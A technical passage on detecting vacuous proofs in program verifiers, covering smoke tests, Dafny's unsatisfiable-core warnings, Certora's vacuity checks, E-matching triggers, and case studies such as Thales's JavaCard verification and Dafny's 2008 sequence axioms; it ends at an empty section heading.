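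Blanchard and colleagues' formula for this rule differs slightly from their explanation. Taken literally, the formula lets an assignment pass on protection only if it is itself protected, and having a test doesn't count. F and G would then need tests too. The table follows the explanation, which agrees with a revision of Frama-C's source code in which every assignment passes on protection. The rule doesn't always find the smallest set of tests, but Blanchard and colleagues saw few redundant ones, and only in functions with unusual `goto` statements.

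The rule classifies points by their C instruction, and the only annotations it uses are those that mark dead code, so it adds no test after an assume statement. If an annotation between F and G made WP assume $n < 0$, it would contradict the precondition, but no test would follow it. The entry test also seems to depend on the function having a precondition. `main` has none, and Blanchard and colleagues' printed output for it shows two tests, neither of them for the entry. A user can close both gaps by writing `check \false` by hand after each assumption and at the top of functions without a precondition.

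### Reachability checks in ESC/Java2

The idea is much older than WP's version. In *Reachability Analysis for Annotated Code*, Janota, Grigore and Moskal (2007) added such tests to ESC/Java2, a verifier for annotated Java programs that OpenJML was later built to replace. They call a statement semantically unreachable if the premises on every path to it are unsatisfiable.

To save tests, the tool starts from late points instead of early ones. If every path to E runs through D, and E is reachable, then D must be reachable too. So the tool first tests a point that has many such predecessors. If the prover can't show that this point is unreachable, the tool counts all these predecessors as reachable without testing them. Otherwise it runs a binary search among them for the earliest unreachable one. If everything in the graph above is reachable, the tool needs three tests, at C, E and G. The test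 at G also covers F, B, A and the entry, but not C or E, since a path to G can avoid either one. However, if the prover fails to detect a contradiction at E, the tool also counts D as reachable, although a separate test at D, with fewer premises, might have found the problem.

Janota and colleagues ran the check on ESC/Java2's own front end, which has 217 classes and 1,890 methods. It needed 3,351 calls to the prover, close to the 3,256 that would have been the minimum if everything had been reachable. They counted these causes of unreachable code:

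| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Contradiction in the specification of the Java library | 5 |
| Informal comment in a library specification, which the tool read as "true" | 1 |
| Call to a method that may change more than the caller's contract allows | 9 |
| Another warning, which hid the code after it | 6 |
| Loop that can't finish within the number of iterations the tool considers | 4 |
| Code that its author knew to be unreachable | 9 |
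| Handler for an exception that no called method declares | 1 |
| Ordinary dead code | 1 |
| Cause not identified | 12 |

Without the new check, ESC/Java2 had not reported the five library contradictions, and the project's hand-written tests for such contradictions had missed them too. For the last twelve cases, Janota and colleagues suspected contradictory specifications in the front end itself but could not find them.

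The nine forbidden calls show how a failed `assert` can hide errors in the code after it. If a method's specification allows it to change only `a`, but it calls another method that may also change `b`, ESC/Java2 inserts `assert false` before the call. The tool gives one warning about the call, then accepts everything after it, even a division by zero.

In the four loop cases, the tool itself introduced the contradiction. By default, ESC/Java2 replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, followed by `assume false` for executions that would need more. If a loop always runs ten times and the tool makes two copies, no execution gets past the loop, and the code after it goes unchecked. Allowing more iterations fixes this, as does supplying an invariant and using the tool's other way of handling loops.

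A proof of false can also reveal a bug in the code. Janota and colleagues give a loop with the header `for (int i = 0; i < 10; j++)`, which increments the wrong variable, so the loop never ends. The tool infers the invariant $i = 0$. The code after the loop can run only if $i \ge 10$, so the tool finds it unreachable.

WP labels its failed tests "Doomed". Blanchard and colleagues take the notion of a doomed statement from Hoenicke and colleagues, whose work computes weakest preconditions with Boogie. Frama-C had no such tests in January 2014, when Correnson (2014), a WP developer, wrote on the project's mailing list that someone needed to find the manpower to build smoke detectors.

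### Smoke tests in current verifiers

Boogie's `/smoke` option inserts `assert false` "in some places" to see whether Boogie can still prove it, according to the manual pages from Debian and Ubuntu (version 2.4.1 in Ubuntu's case). The `/smokeTimeout` option sets the time limit.

In SPARK, the switch `--proof-warnings=on` makes GNATprove look for preconditions, postconditions and assume statements that are always false, dead code where the program branches, and unreachable parts of complex Boolean expressions. AdaCore says the warnings can reveal mistakes in code or annotations, and also act as a "smoke detector" for errors in GNATprove itself that produce contradictory premises. The switch is off by default because GNATprove has to call a prover for each possible warning, which takes about one second.

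Why3 has no need to choose program points, since its detector works on goals that a prover has already proved. It negates each of them and sends the negation to the same prover with the same time limit. Suppose the goal is

$$\forall x.\; q(x) \Rightarrow p(x)$$

The default mode, "top", negates the whole formula and has the prover try to prove $\neg \forall x.\,(q(x) \Rightarrow p(x))$. If the prover can prove both a statement and its negation, the axioms in scope must be contradictory. This mode can't find a contradiction in $q$ itself. For the function that requires both $x < 0$ and $x > 0$, the original goal is true whatever the axioms are, so the prover can't prove its negation from consistent axioms.

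A deeper mode handles that case. It keeps the premise and negates only the conclusion:

$$\forall x.\; q(x) \Rightarrow \neg p(x)$$

If no $x$ satisfies $q$, this formula is also provable, and the detector reports it. (The manual prints "and" instead of the implication. That would make the formula false whenever no $x$ satisfies $q$, so it could not detect the case the manual describes.) The manual adds that smoke in this mode does not always mean there is a mistake, because a program can contain a path that no execution takes.

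The Move Prover verifies smart contracts written in Move. According to Aptos Labs' *Move Prover User Guide*, its option `--check-inconsistency` adds an impossible assertion to each function it verifies and reports a problem if verification still succeeds. One of the tool's test files, which Rust Digger reproduces, contains a function with `assume false`, for which the Move Prover reports "an inconsistent assumption in the function". Because the option adds only one assertion per function, it can't find a contradiction confined to one branch, such as the one after the call to `g`. A function that always aborts never returns normally, so its postcondition also holds vacuously. CertiK's *The Move Prover* shows that the tool reports such a function only if the user adds the flag `--unconditional-abort-as-inconsistency`.

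The Java verifier VerCors can run on Silicon, a verifier for Viper, which is an intermediate language like Boogie. VerCors has a `refute` statement for writing smoke tests by hand. A `refute` statement fails if the tool can prove the given condition. In one test file, `refute false` stands inside `if (false)`. The expected verdict is "Fail" because the statement is unreachable, so the tool can prove `false` there.

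| Tool | How to run smoke tests | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Frama-C/WP | `-wp-smoke-tests` | Preconditions, contract cases, loops, calls, dead code |
| Boogie | `/smoke` | "Some places" in the program |
| Why3 | Option of the `replay` command | Every proved goal |
| SPARK | `--proof-warnings=on` | Contracts, assume statements, branches, Boolean expressions |
| Move Prover | `--check-inconsistency` | One assertion per function |
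| VerCors on Viper's Silicon | `refute false`, by hand | Points that the user chooses |
| OpenJML | Automatic after a successful proof | Method exit and every assertion |

Of these tools, only OpenJML tests for contradictions by default. Cok describes the check as a standard part of how the tool analyzes a method. The others may report that every goal is proved without having run any smoke tests, so a reviewer has to ask which options the team used.

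### Intended dead code

Programs often contain code that should never run. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a division function that guards against a zero divisor. A version of it computes an average:

```c
/*@ requires count > 0;
    ensures \result == total / count; */
int average(int total, int count) {
  if (count == 0) {
    //@ assert \false;
    return -1;
  }
  return total / count;
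}
```

The precondition excludes a `count` of 0, so WP can prove false inside the `if`. Without the annotation, a smoke test there would fail. The developer may still want to keep the check, for example because unverified code also calls `average`. Code can also be legitimately dead because of a restriction to a particular hardware architecture, or because it protects against attacks that deliberately cause hardware faults.

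The line `assert \false` marks the branch as dead. `assert` is the right annotation here because it states a fact that WP should prove and may then use. WP proves it from `count > 0` and `count == 0` and puts no smoke test on the branch. If someone later weakens the precondition to `count >= 0`, the branch becomes reachable and the proof fails, so the user learns that the comment "this never happens" is no longer true.

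SPARK's pragma `Warnings` gives less protection because it suppresses every message with matching text in a stretch of the source file and leaves the verifier nothing to prove. The developer can add a reason, but GNATprove cannot check it. For code that a configuration constant switches off, the developer can also disable the warnings on the constant itself.

A proved `assert \false` marker can still hide a mistake, because the premises WP uses to prove it may be false. For example, an axiom might limit a sensor's readings to between 0 and 100, although a broken sensor returns 255. If the program has a branch for readings above 100, the axiom makes that branch dead, and a smoke test there fails. This warning is useful because the axiom is consistent, so a search for contradictions among the axioms alone would find nothing. If a developer dismisses the warning and adds `assert \false`, WP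 proves the marker and the warning disappears. Before marking a branch, developers should therefore check which premise makes it dead and whether that premise is true of the real system.

Sometimes a mismatch between code and contract doesn't show which of them is wrong. In another example from Blanchard and colleagues, a function requires a valid pointer but returns 42 if the pointer is null. WP accepts the function, and the smoke test on `return 42` fails. Either the null check is unnecessary, or the programmer meant to allow null pointers and wrote too strong a precondition. In the second case, a marker would leave the error in place.

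### The JavaCard Virtual Machine

Blanchard and colleagues report the most detailed figures on smoke tests in practice, from a project at Thales. Thales verified a JavaCard Virtual Machine, the program that runs small applications on a smart card, and obtained a certificate at EAL7, the highest assurance level of the Common Criteria for security products. The code has over 7,000 lines of C, with more than 30,000 lines of ACSL annotations. WP generates over 80,000 verification conditions from it, and proving them takes more than four hours on a 12-core computer.

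WP generated 2,350 smoke tests:

| What the tests looked for | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code, including code after a call with a contradictory postcondition | 1,089 | 37 |
| Calls that never return | 732 | 0 |
| Contradictory preconditions | 363 | 0 |
| Contract cases that can't occur | 150 | 0 |
| Contradictory loop invariants | 16 | 0 |

All 37 failures were dead code justified by the assumptions made for that version of the product, and markers would have suppressed them. Frama-C's analysis of the control-flow graph alone found 7 of them, and WP's built-in simplifier, Qed, found another 24. Only the remaining 6 needed the SMT solver Alt-Ergo.

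These results are for a mature specification. Thales had used smoke tests throughout the project, and according to Blanchard and colleagues, the tests guided the first steps of the verification in particular, when the team was introducing assumptions to limit which code to analyze. The paper doesn't report how many contradictions the tests found along the way. It also gives no detection rate, because nobody planted contradictions to see how many the tests would catch. The evidence that the final specification has no other contradictions consists of the tests that passed and a rigorous review of the code and annotations, which raised no further suspicion.

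The smoke tests added about 20 minutes, or 8%, to WP's proof time. In ESC/Java2, reachability checks took 34.8% of the total running time, increasing it by more than half. Much of the difference is probably because ESC/Java2 builds one large verification condition per method, so a few extra prover calls add substantially to the total time, whereas WP had more than 30 verification conditions for every smoke test.

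Tests that pass take up most of the time. A failed test ends as soon as the solver finds its proof, but a passed test often runs until the time limit. If all 2,313 passed tests had used the full two seconds, they would have needed about 77 minutes on a single processor. Running them in parallel and reusing earlier results reduced the time. Even so, Blanchard and colleagues report that users generally switch smoke tests off while they write and debug specifications, and switch them on for nightly builds and the final run.

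With a time limit of one second, Alt-Ergo found only 1 of the 6 failures it found with WP's default of two seconds. It found no more with limits of 3, 5 and 10 seconds than with the default. Two seconds was therefore a reasonable choice for this project on this computer, but a slower machine or a specification with more axioms may need longer. A team can find its own limit by raising it until the number of failures stops growing. That number can still be too low, because the solver cannot find some contradictions however long it runs.

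## Checking whether a proof used its goal

Smoke tests send the solver extra queries, but a verifier can also look for contradictions in the proofs it already has. If a proof still works with the goal left out, the premises contradict one another.

### What an unsatisfiable core reveals

For a goal $C$ and assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, the solver receives the formulas

$$A_1,\; A_2,\; \dots,\; A_n,\; \neg C$$

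When the proof succeeds, many SMT solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core $K$, a subset of these formulas that is already contradictory by itself. If the negated goal isn't in the core, only assumptions are left in it:

$$\neg C \notin K \;\Rightarrow\; K \subseteq \{A_1, \dots, A_n\}$$

So the assumptions contradict one another, and the proof is vacuous.

The function that requires both $x < 0$ and $x > 0$ returns $x$, and its postcondition is that the result $r$ equals 42. The solver receives $x < 0$, $x > 0$, $r = x$ and the negated goal $r \neq 42$, and the core can be just $\{x < 0,\; x > 0\}$, which omits the negated goal. If a function instead returns $n + 1$ and its postcondition is that the result is greater than $n$, the solver receives $r = n + 1$ and the negated goal $r \le n$. Each is satisfiable without the other, so every core must contain both.

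### Dafny's warnings on the Find example

Dafny has offered this check since version 4.4. A post on Dafny's blog introduced it with a search function that nobody has implemented yet. In shortened form:

```dafny
method Find(xs: seq<int>, start: int, end: int)
  returns (i: int)
  requires start < |xs| && end < |xs|
  ensures start < i < end

method CallFind() {
  var xs := [42, 43];
  var i := Find(xs, 0, 1);
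  assert xs[i] == 42;
}
```

The postcondition can be satisfied in most calls. For example, with a start of 0 and an end of 5, the result can be any integer from 1 to 4. But `CallFind` passes 0 and 1, and no integer lies strictly between them. To check the assertion, the solver receives `xs = [42, 43]`, $0 < i$, $i < 1$ and the negated goal `xs[i] != 42`. The two bounds on $i$ contradict each other, so they form an unsatisfiable core without the negated goal.

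By default, Dafny accepts the program without warnings. With the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, it still accepts the program but gives two warnings that begin "proved using contradictory assumptions". One is about the assertion, and the other is about the implicit goal that `i` is a valid index. The call's preconditions get no warning because Dafny proves $0 < 2$ and $1 < 2$ before it assumes the bad postcondition.

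*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) uses a variant in which `Find` also takes a value to look for, and its postcondition states that the element at index `i` equals that value. The caller looks for 47 in the same sequence. Tomb and Joshi trace the contradiction to the adjacent indices, but there is also a second contradiction because 47 isn't in the sequence. A developer who corrected the bounds to allow 0 and 1 would still have a contradictory postcondition at this call. The contract also needs a precondition that the value is present, or a result that means "not found".

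A related option, `--warn-redundant-assumptions`, looks for assumptions that no proof used. The blog's example is a binary search that requires a sorted array but has no postcondition about the result. Dafny then has to prove little more than that every array access is in range, which doesn't depend on the order of the elements, so it reports an "unnecessary requires clause".

The binary search contains no contradiction, and everything Dafny proved about it is true. The warning may still point to a mistake, in this case a missing postcondition. If the method had to guarantee that a result of $-1$ means the key is absent, the proof would need the sorted order.

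### From the core back to the source code

A core consists of solver formulas, so the verifier needs a way to trace them to lines of the program. Tomb and Joshi built this into Boogie and Dafny. Boogie first reduces the program to assert and assume statements. For example, the assignment `x := x + 1` becomes the assumption $x_1 = x_0 + 1$ about two versions of the variable. Boogie then gives each statement a label $L$, which records its origin, and a Boolean variable $v_L$, which works as a switch:

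$$wp(\texttt{assume}_L\; P,\; Q) = (v_L \Rightarrow P) \Rightarrow Q$$
$$wp(\texttt{assert}_L\; P,\; Q) = (v_L \land P) \land Q$$

The solver receives the negated verification condition and the constraint that every switch is on. The formulas then reduce to the ordinary rules for assume and assert. The core lists the switches that had to be on for the proof to succeed.

If an assumption's switch is off, $v_L \Rightarrow P$ is true regardless of $P$, so the assumption contributes nothing. If an assertion's switch is off, $v_L \land P$ is false, as if the assertion were `assert false`. So when an assertion's switch is missing from the core, the solver has in effect proved `false` at that point. This is equivalent to a failed smoke test but needs no extra query.

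Each assertion has its own switch, so one query can check several assertions. This matters because Dafny normally sends all the assertions in a method to the solver in one batch, according to its reference manual.

Tomb and Joshi define coverage more broadly than vacuity. In a program that passes verification, an element is covered if at least one change to it could make verification fail. The idea comes from model checking, where researchers first measured coverage by changing one element at a time and repeating the proof. A core gives an approximate answer from a single proof. What an uncovered element means depends on its role:

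| Element missing from the core | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Assertion, postcondition or loop invariant that the verifier has to prove; precondition at a call | The proof of it is vacuous |
| Assume statement; the function's own precondition; postcondition of a called function; invariant assumed inside the loop | The proof doesn't need this assumption |
| Assignment or call | The specification doesn't constrain this code, or the code is unreachable |

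A loop invariant appears in two rows because the verifier both proves and assumes it. Boogie gives separate labels to the invariant's two checks and to the assumption. With the option `--verification-coverage-report`, Dafny also produces a copy of the source code, colored to show which parts the proofs used, partly used or didn't use.

### Overhead and warnings in four projects

Tomb and Joshi, who both work at Amazon, ran the analysis on two public Amazon Web Services (AWS) libraries, a non-public project and Dafny's standard library:

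| Project | Goals | Time without analysis | Time with analysis | Change in median query time | Failed proofs, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Encryption SDK | 2,122 | 780 s | 1,100 s | +1% | 2 → 4 |
| AWS Cryptographic Material Providers Library | 4,981 | 720 s | 1,200 s | +3% | 1 → 2 |
| Non-public project | 11,042 | 4,900 s | 8,400 s | −4% | 3 → 15 |
| Dafny standard library | 4,647 | 280 s | 330 s | +6% | 0 → 7 |

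The average time per query rose by between 20% and 73%, although the median hardly changed. A few very hard queries account for most of the extra time. Dafny's blog post had put the increase at roughly 30%.

The more serious drawback may be the failed proofs, which rose from 6 to 28 across the four projects. Tomb and Joshi also repeated the proofs of two projects five times each, changing variable names, declaration order and the solver's random choices in ways that don't affect the meaning. With the analysis on, failures rose from 18 to 85 in the non-public project and from 13 to 42 in the standard library. They conclude that the analysis may be hard to use on code whose proofs already fail after small changes, but is unlikely to make stable proofs unstable. These failures don't endanger soundness, because a failed proof is visible. A team can keep its ordinary verification run and run the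 analysis separately.

The analysis produced about 700 warnings. Added up over the four projects, their causes were:

| Cause | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary precondition or assume statement | 270 |
| Unnecessary assertion | 267 |
| Contradiction in Dafny's built-in axioms | 69 |
| Impossible case in a proof or specification | 40 |
| Intentional proof by contradiction | 31 |
| `assume false` | 17 |
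| Runtime test of a fact that Dafny had proved | 9 |
| Dead code | 2 |

The 69 warnings about Dafny's own axioms all came from the Cryptographic Material Providers Library. They revealed an inconsistency in the axioms that describe which objects in memory are new. The Dafny developers have since fixed it. This is the best evidence that the check is useful, because no review of the library's code could have found the fault. But the labels belong to statements in the user's program, so a core can show that a proof didn't need its goal without showing which built-in axiom was responsible.

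Some of the 267 "unnecessary" assertions may still be needed. A solver often applies an axiom only when a certain kind of term appears in the formula, and programmers sometimes add an assertion just to supply that term. The proof doesn't use the fact that the assertion states, so Dafny may report the assertion as redundant, but the proof fails without it. The only safe way to act on such a warning is to delete the assertion and run the verifier again.

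Tomb and Joshi could compare the core analysis with Boogie's smoke tests only on the non-public project, because the smoke tests failed on many of the other programs. Verifying that project took about 11,000 seconds with smoke tests and 8,400 with the core analysis, and the smoke tests required about 3.5 times as much solver work. The smoke tests gave 2,897 warnings and the core analysis 78. Tomb and Joshi didn't classify the smoke-test warnings, which referred to the translated Boogie code, so it is unknown how many pointed to contradictions that the core analysis missed. This slowdown doesn't apply to smoke tests in general, since WP's took little time on the JavaCard Virtual Machine.

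### Certora's vacuity check

The Certora Prover verifies smart contracts, mostly written in Solidity, against rules in its own specification language. A `require` statement in a rule works like an assume statement. Certora's "vacuity check" is a smoke test and doesn't inspect a core. According to Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the tool appends `assert false` to each rule. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* explains that the check ignores the user's assertions and tests whether any execution can reach the end of the rule. For example, it catches a rule that requires both `x > 2` and `x < 1`. The check runs only with the option `--rule_sanity`.

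In smart contracts, a contradiction often involves the called code. A Solidity function can revert, which means that it aborts and undoes its changes, and by default the Prover ignores every execution in which that happens. Certora's *Vacuity* gives a rule that amounts to this:

```
require amount > balance;  // e.g. 11 > 10
sub(user, amount);         // 10 - 11 reverts
assert false;              // "verified"
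```

The `require` statement and the code of `sub` are each satisfiable. But subtracting more than the balance always makes `sub` revert, so no execution reaches the assertion. If the rule calls `sub@withrevert` instead, the Prover keeps these executions, and the rule can assert that the call reverts.

In another of Certora's examples, the contradiction is harder to spot. A rule deposits an amount, transfers it to a recipient and asserts that the recipient's balance is positive. Both calls use the same variable for their environment, which includes the money sent with the call. `deposit` reverts if no money is sent, and `transfer` reverts if any is. The two calls can't both succeed, so the rule passes whatever the contract does. Using separate environment variables would remove the conflict.

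A test at the end of a rule can't detect an impossible condition inside an assertion. If `x` is an unsigned integer, the assertion `(x < 0) => (x >= 5)` is always true because `x` is never negative. Executions reach the end of the rule, so the vacuity check passes. The option's advanced mode has a separate check that reports when the left side of an implication is always false.

Certora's counterpart to Dafny's core analysis is the `--coverage_info` option. Certora's *Coverage Info* describes it as finding a minimal subset of commands, from the contract and the rules, that matter for the proof. In its example, a rule requires that `other` and `manager` differ, calls an arbitrary function of the contract, and then asserts that `newManager` differs from at least one of them. `newManager` cannot equal both, so the assertion holds whatever the function does. The premises are consistent and the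 proof uses its goal, so a check for contradictions would find nothing wrong. The coverage display shows that the proof never used the function call. In basic mode, however, the analysis may label relevant commands as irrelevant or irrelevant ones as relevant, so a surprising result is worth confirming in the slower advanced mode.

### Contradictions that the core doesn't show

A core that contains the negated goal doesn't show that the premises are consistent. One reason is that solvers don't guarantee the smallest possible core. For the assertion in `CallFind`, the solver could also return

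$$\{\,0 < i,\;\; i < 1,\;\; \mathit{xs}[i] \neq 42\,\}$$

This set is unsatisfiable too, though the last formula isn't needed for the contradiction. Dafny would find the goal in the core and give no warning about a vacuous proof. Tomb and Joshi write that, anecdotally, they haven't seen this cause problems, but they didn't measure how close the cores were to minimal. A missed contradiction has no visible symptoms, so experience alone is weak evidence of how often it happens.

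It would help to shrink the core, which a tool can do by removing one formula at a time and checking with the solver whether the rest is still unsatisfiable. If a minimal core contains the negated goal, the assumptions in that core are consistent and the goal follows from them, so the proof is real. Removing the negated goal is a smoke test with fewer premises, and it has the same weakness, because the tool has to keep the formula if the solver returns "unknown".

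Even a minimal core can omit a contradiction in the assumptions, because the same formulas may have several minimal cores. Suppose the last line of `CallFind` were `assert xs[0] == 42`. The solver could refute the negated goal using either the contradictory bounds on `i` or the fact that the sequence is `[42, 43]`. If it uses the sequence, Dafny gives no warning, which is correct for this assertion because it does hold. But the contract of `Find` is still wrong, and a false assertion on the next line would verify. A smoke test after the call could reveal the fault before anyone wrote that line.

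The check also requires a successful proof. A contradictory loop invariant fails to verify on loop entry, so Dafny does not analyze dependencies for the definition that contains it, because it does so only for verified definitions.

### Proofs that don't need their goal on purpose

A proof by contradiction is meant to reach an impossible situation. This Dafny lemma shows that an even number can't be 7:

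```dafny
lemma EvenIsNotSeven(n: int)
  requires n % 2 == 0
  ensures n != 7
{
  if n == 7 {
    assert {:contradiction} false;
  }
}
```

Inside the `if`, Dafny assumes that $n = 7$ and that $n$ is even. This contradiction is intentional, so the attribute `{:contradiction}` suppresses the warning Dafny would otherwise give about the assertion. The lemma's conclusion is still a real result, because the precondition alone is satisfiable.

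Tomb and Joshi describe the warnings as free of false positives, except for such proofs, which caused 31 warnings in their study. The `{:contradiction}` attribute is risky because it suppresses the warning whatever the contradiction is. If the precondition also contained a mistake that no integer could satisfy, the assertion would still verify without a warning. A reviewer should therefore search for the attribute and check that each case is impossible for the reason the author had in mind. As with markers for dead code, it helps to assert `false` there, because a different condition might still verify after a change makes the case possible.

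### Choosing between the two tests

For Dafny users, the core analysis is a sensible default. Dafny's blog recommends it as a standard part of verification, with both warnings switched on in the project's configuration file. Users don't have to decide where to put tests, and the warnings identify the goals whose proofs carry no information. The analysis can also catch contradictions that a smoke test misses. If the solver used a contradiction to prove a goal, the contradiction is already part of the proof, whereas in a smoke test the solver has to find it again within the test's own time limit. A proposed document for Verus describes the same kind of check, modeled on the one in Dafny and Boogie.

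Smoke tests are more useful while a specification is still incomplete and many proofs fail. They also suit newly written contracts for bodyless functions, since few goals may depend on them yet. In Dafny, a user can write a short method that calls the function with typical and extreme arguments, put `assert false` after one call at a time, and check whether the assertion verifies. For `Find`, the arguments would include equal, adjacent and distant indices.

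Smoke tests and the core analysis are both worth running before anyone relies on a finished verification. A smoke test can find the bad contract when the only assertion after the call is `xs[0] == 42`, and the core analysis can find a contradiction at a point where nobody placed a smoke test.

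## Why a solver can miss a contradiction

Smoke tests and the core analysis both rely on the solver to derive false from contradictory premises. If the premises have no quantifiers, as with $x < 0$ and $x > 0$, the solver usually succeeds at once. But most axioms are quantified over every value of a variable, and a solver can't try every integer. It has to pick values, and it misses the contradiction if it never picks the right ones.

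### Triggers and E-matching

Most program verifiers have the solver pick values by a method called E-matching. Each quantified axiom has a trigger, a pattern of terms containing the axiom's variables, which either a person writes or a tool infers. Boogie puts the trigger in braces:

```
axiom (forall x: int :: {f(x)} f(x) > 0);
```

The solver compares the trigger with the concrete terms in the query. If the query contains `f(7)`, the trigger matches with $x = 7$, and the solver adds the instance $f(7) > 0$ as an ordinary formula. It also uses known equalities (the "E" in the name). With the trigger `f(g(x))`, the term `f(a)` matches once the solver has established that $a = g(3)$.

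E-matching runs in rounds because an instance can contain new terms that match further triggers. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a new solver for program verification that first looks for truth values satisfying the formulas it has so far. If it finds them, it matches all the active triggers against its terms, adds at most 85 of the resulting instances, and looks again. If there is still no contradiction and no trigger matches anything new, the solver returns "unknown".

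A trigger has to be loose enough that the solver uses the axiom when it is needed, but strict enough that the solver doesn't instantiate it forever. *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (Extended Version)* (Bugariu, Ter-Gabrielyan and Müller, 2023) gives an axiom about linked lists which states that every length `len(x)` is positive and that a node's list is one longer than the list of the next node, `nxt(x)`. Its trigger is `len(nxt(x))`. The solver can't prove $\mathit{len}(7) > 0$, although this follows directly from the axiom, because the query contains no term of the form `len(nxt(...))`. With the looser trigger `len(x)`, the term `len(7)` would produce an instance containing `len(nxt(7))`, which would match again and produce `len(nxt(nxt(7)))`, and so on in an endless cycle called a matching loop.

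A strict trigger can block a proof of false, in which case the smoke test passes and the user gets no warning of the contradiction. When a strict trigger instead blocks the proof of a true assertion, the user gets an error message and can investigate.

### A contradiction that needs one term

Take two axioms that contradict each other for every integer:

```
axiom (forall x: int :: {f(x)} f(x) > 0);
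axiom (forall x: int :: {f(x)} f(x) < 0);

procedure P() { assert false; }

procedure Q() {
  var t: int;
  t := f(7);
  assert 1 == 2;
}

procedure R() { assert f(7) == 100; }
```

`P` is a smoke test in a program that doesn't mention `f`. The solver has no term to match, so it adds no instance and returns "unknown". The test passes, and it would still pass with a longer time limit. In `Q`, the term `f(7)` produces $f(7) > 0$ and $f(7) < 0$, so the solver accepts $1 = 2$ and would accept any other claim.

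`R` is harder to catch with a smoke test because the goal itself supplies the term. The solver receives $f(7) \neq 100$, matches `f(7)` and finds the contradiction, so the assertion verifies. A smoke test at the same point replaces this goal with false, which removes the only mention of `f`, so the test passes even though the assertion's proof was vacuous. The core analysis can catch this contradiction because the proof uses only the two axioms, so the core can omit the negated goal even though the term came from it. However, a tool that tried to confirm the result by sending the solver only the two axioms would get "unknown".

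E-matching can miss a contradiction no matter which terms are available. Bugariu and colleagues mention the axiom that $x = y$ for all integers $x$ and $y$. It is false, but it contains no function that could serve as a trigger, because solvers don't allow equality in triggers. E-matching never applies the axiom unless the user adds a trigger with some other function of $x$ and $y$.

### A contradiction that needs too many terms

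A developer who wants to treat a hash function as free of collisions might write this, with `TwoTo256` standing for $2^{256}$:

```
axiom (forall x: int, y: int :: {hash(x), hash(y)}
         hash(x) == hash(y) ==> x == y);
axiom (forall x: int :: {hash(x)}
         0 <= hash(x) && hash(x) < TwoTo256);
```

Each axiom is consistent alone. A function that returns its input satisfies the first, and one that always returns 0 satisfies the second. Together they contradict each other by the pigeonhole principle. Among $2^{256} + 1$ different integers, at least two must share one of the $2^{256}$ possible hash values, and the first axiom then implies that they are equal.

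Here the solver can have plenty of terms and still find no contradiction. If a program mentions `hash(1)`, `hash(2)` and `hash(3)`, the instances require three different values in the permitted range, and 0, 1 and 2 satisfy them. In general, $n$ inputs can have the hash values 0 to $n - 1$ as long as $n$ is at most $2^{256}$. Any refutation by instances therefore needs more than $2^{256}$ inputs, which would take over $10^{60}$ years at a billion inputs per second.

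A tester can expose such a contradiction by shrinking the constant. With 2 in place of $2^{256}$, the three terms above are enough to expose it, because the three inputs have only the values 0 and 1 available. A contradiction at 2 doesn't always carry over to the original constant, but it gives a reviewer a specific case to think through.

The hash axioms can cause harm even though the solver can't refute them. The project might later import a lemma, correctly proved by induction, that a function can map the integers 0 to $k - 1$ to $k$ different values below $m$ only if $k \le m$. Applying the lemma to `hash` with $k = 2^{256} + 1$ and $m = 2^{256}$ gives $2^{256} + 1 \le 2^{256}$ in a single step. Every goal after the call to the lemma then verifies.

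### Dafny's sequence axioms of June 2008

Something like the first example happened in Dafny. Its axioms for sequences from June 2008 contained a contradiction that, according to Bugariu and colleagues, came to light only over a year later. Five of the axioms are enough to show it. In simplified notation, and for all values of the variables:

```
(1) ElemType(Type(t)) == t
(2) typ(Empty(t)) == Type(t)
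(3) typ(Build(s, i, v, n)) == Type(typ(v))
(4) typ(s) == Type(ElemType(typ(s))) ==> 0 <= Len(s)
(5) typ(s) == Type(typ(v)) ==> Len(Build(s, i, v, n)) == n
```

`typ` gives the type of a value, `Type(t)` is the type of sequences with elements of type `t`, and `ElemType` gives the element type of a sequence type. `Build(s, i, v, n)` is the sequence `s` with `v` at index `i` and with length `n`. Nothing prevents `n` from being negative.

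The contradiction appears if the query contains this term, for an arbitrary value `v`:

```
Len(Build(Empty(typ(v)), 0, v, -1))
```

Let $B$ be the sequence inside `Len`. It is built from an empty sequence of the right type, with `v` at index 0, and its stated length is $-1$.

1. By (2), the empty sequence has the type `Type(typ(v))`. The premise of (5) therefore holds, and $\mathit{Len}(B) = -1$.
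2. By (3), $B$ has the same type. By (1), its element type is `typ(v)`, so the premise of (4) holds too, and $0 \le \mathit{Len}(B)$.

Nobody would write such a term on purpose, and ordinary programs build sequences of non-negative length. Checking the five axioms by themselves doesn't reveal the contradiction either, because they contain no concrete term to start from. Adding a premise to (5) that rules out negative lengths fixes the problem.

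### Synthesizing the missing term

Bugariu and colleagues, whose article extends a conference paper from 2021, built a tool that searches for such terms automatically. They explain it with two axioms that amount to $f(x) \neq 7$ for every $x$ and $f(g(y)) = y$ for every $y$. The contradiction needs the term `f(g(7))`, for which the first axiom excludes the value 7 and the second requires it. The tool finds the term in four steps:

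1. It groups axioms that share function symbols, since contradictory axioms must put conflicting demands on some function. Here both mention `f`.
2. It looks for substitutions that make the axioms talk about the same term. Setting $x = g(y)$ turns $f(x)$ into $f(g(y))$.
3. It drops the quantifiers and asks a solver for values that violate one axiom and satisfy the other: $f(x) = 7$, $f(g(y)) = y$ and $x = g(y)$. This forces $y = 7$. Putting the values into the triggers gives the candidate `f(g(7))`.
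4. It adds the candidate to the original axioms, wrapped in a new function without any meaning of its own, and runs E-matching again. If the answer is now "unsatisfiable", the tool strips out unneeded parts of the term and reports the rest.

If the candidate fails, the tool tries other values or another substitution, or adds more axioms to the group. In the Dafny example, it started from axioms (4) and (5) and proposed `Len(Build(t, 0, v, -1))` for an unknown sequence `t`. That was not enough, because (5) doesn't apply if `t` has the wrong type for `v`. After adding axiom (2), the tool produced the term with `Empty(typ(v))`.

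Step 4 guarantees that any reported term lets the solver refute the formulas. If the tool reports nothing, the formulas may still be contradictory, because the search limits the size of the groups and the number of attempts.

### How many contradictions the search found

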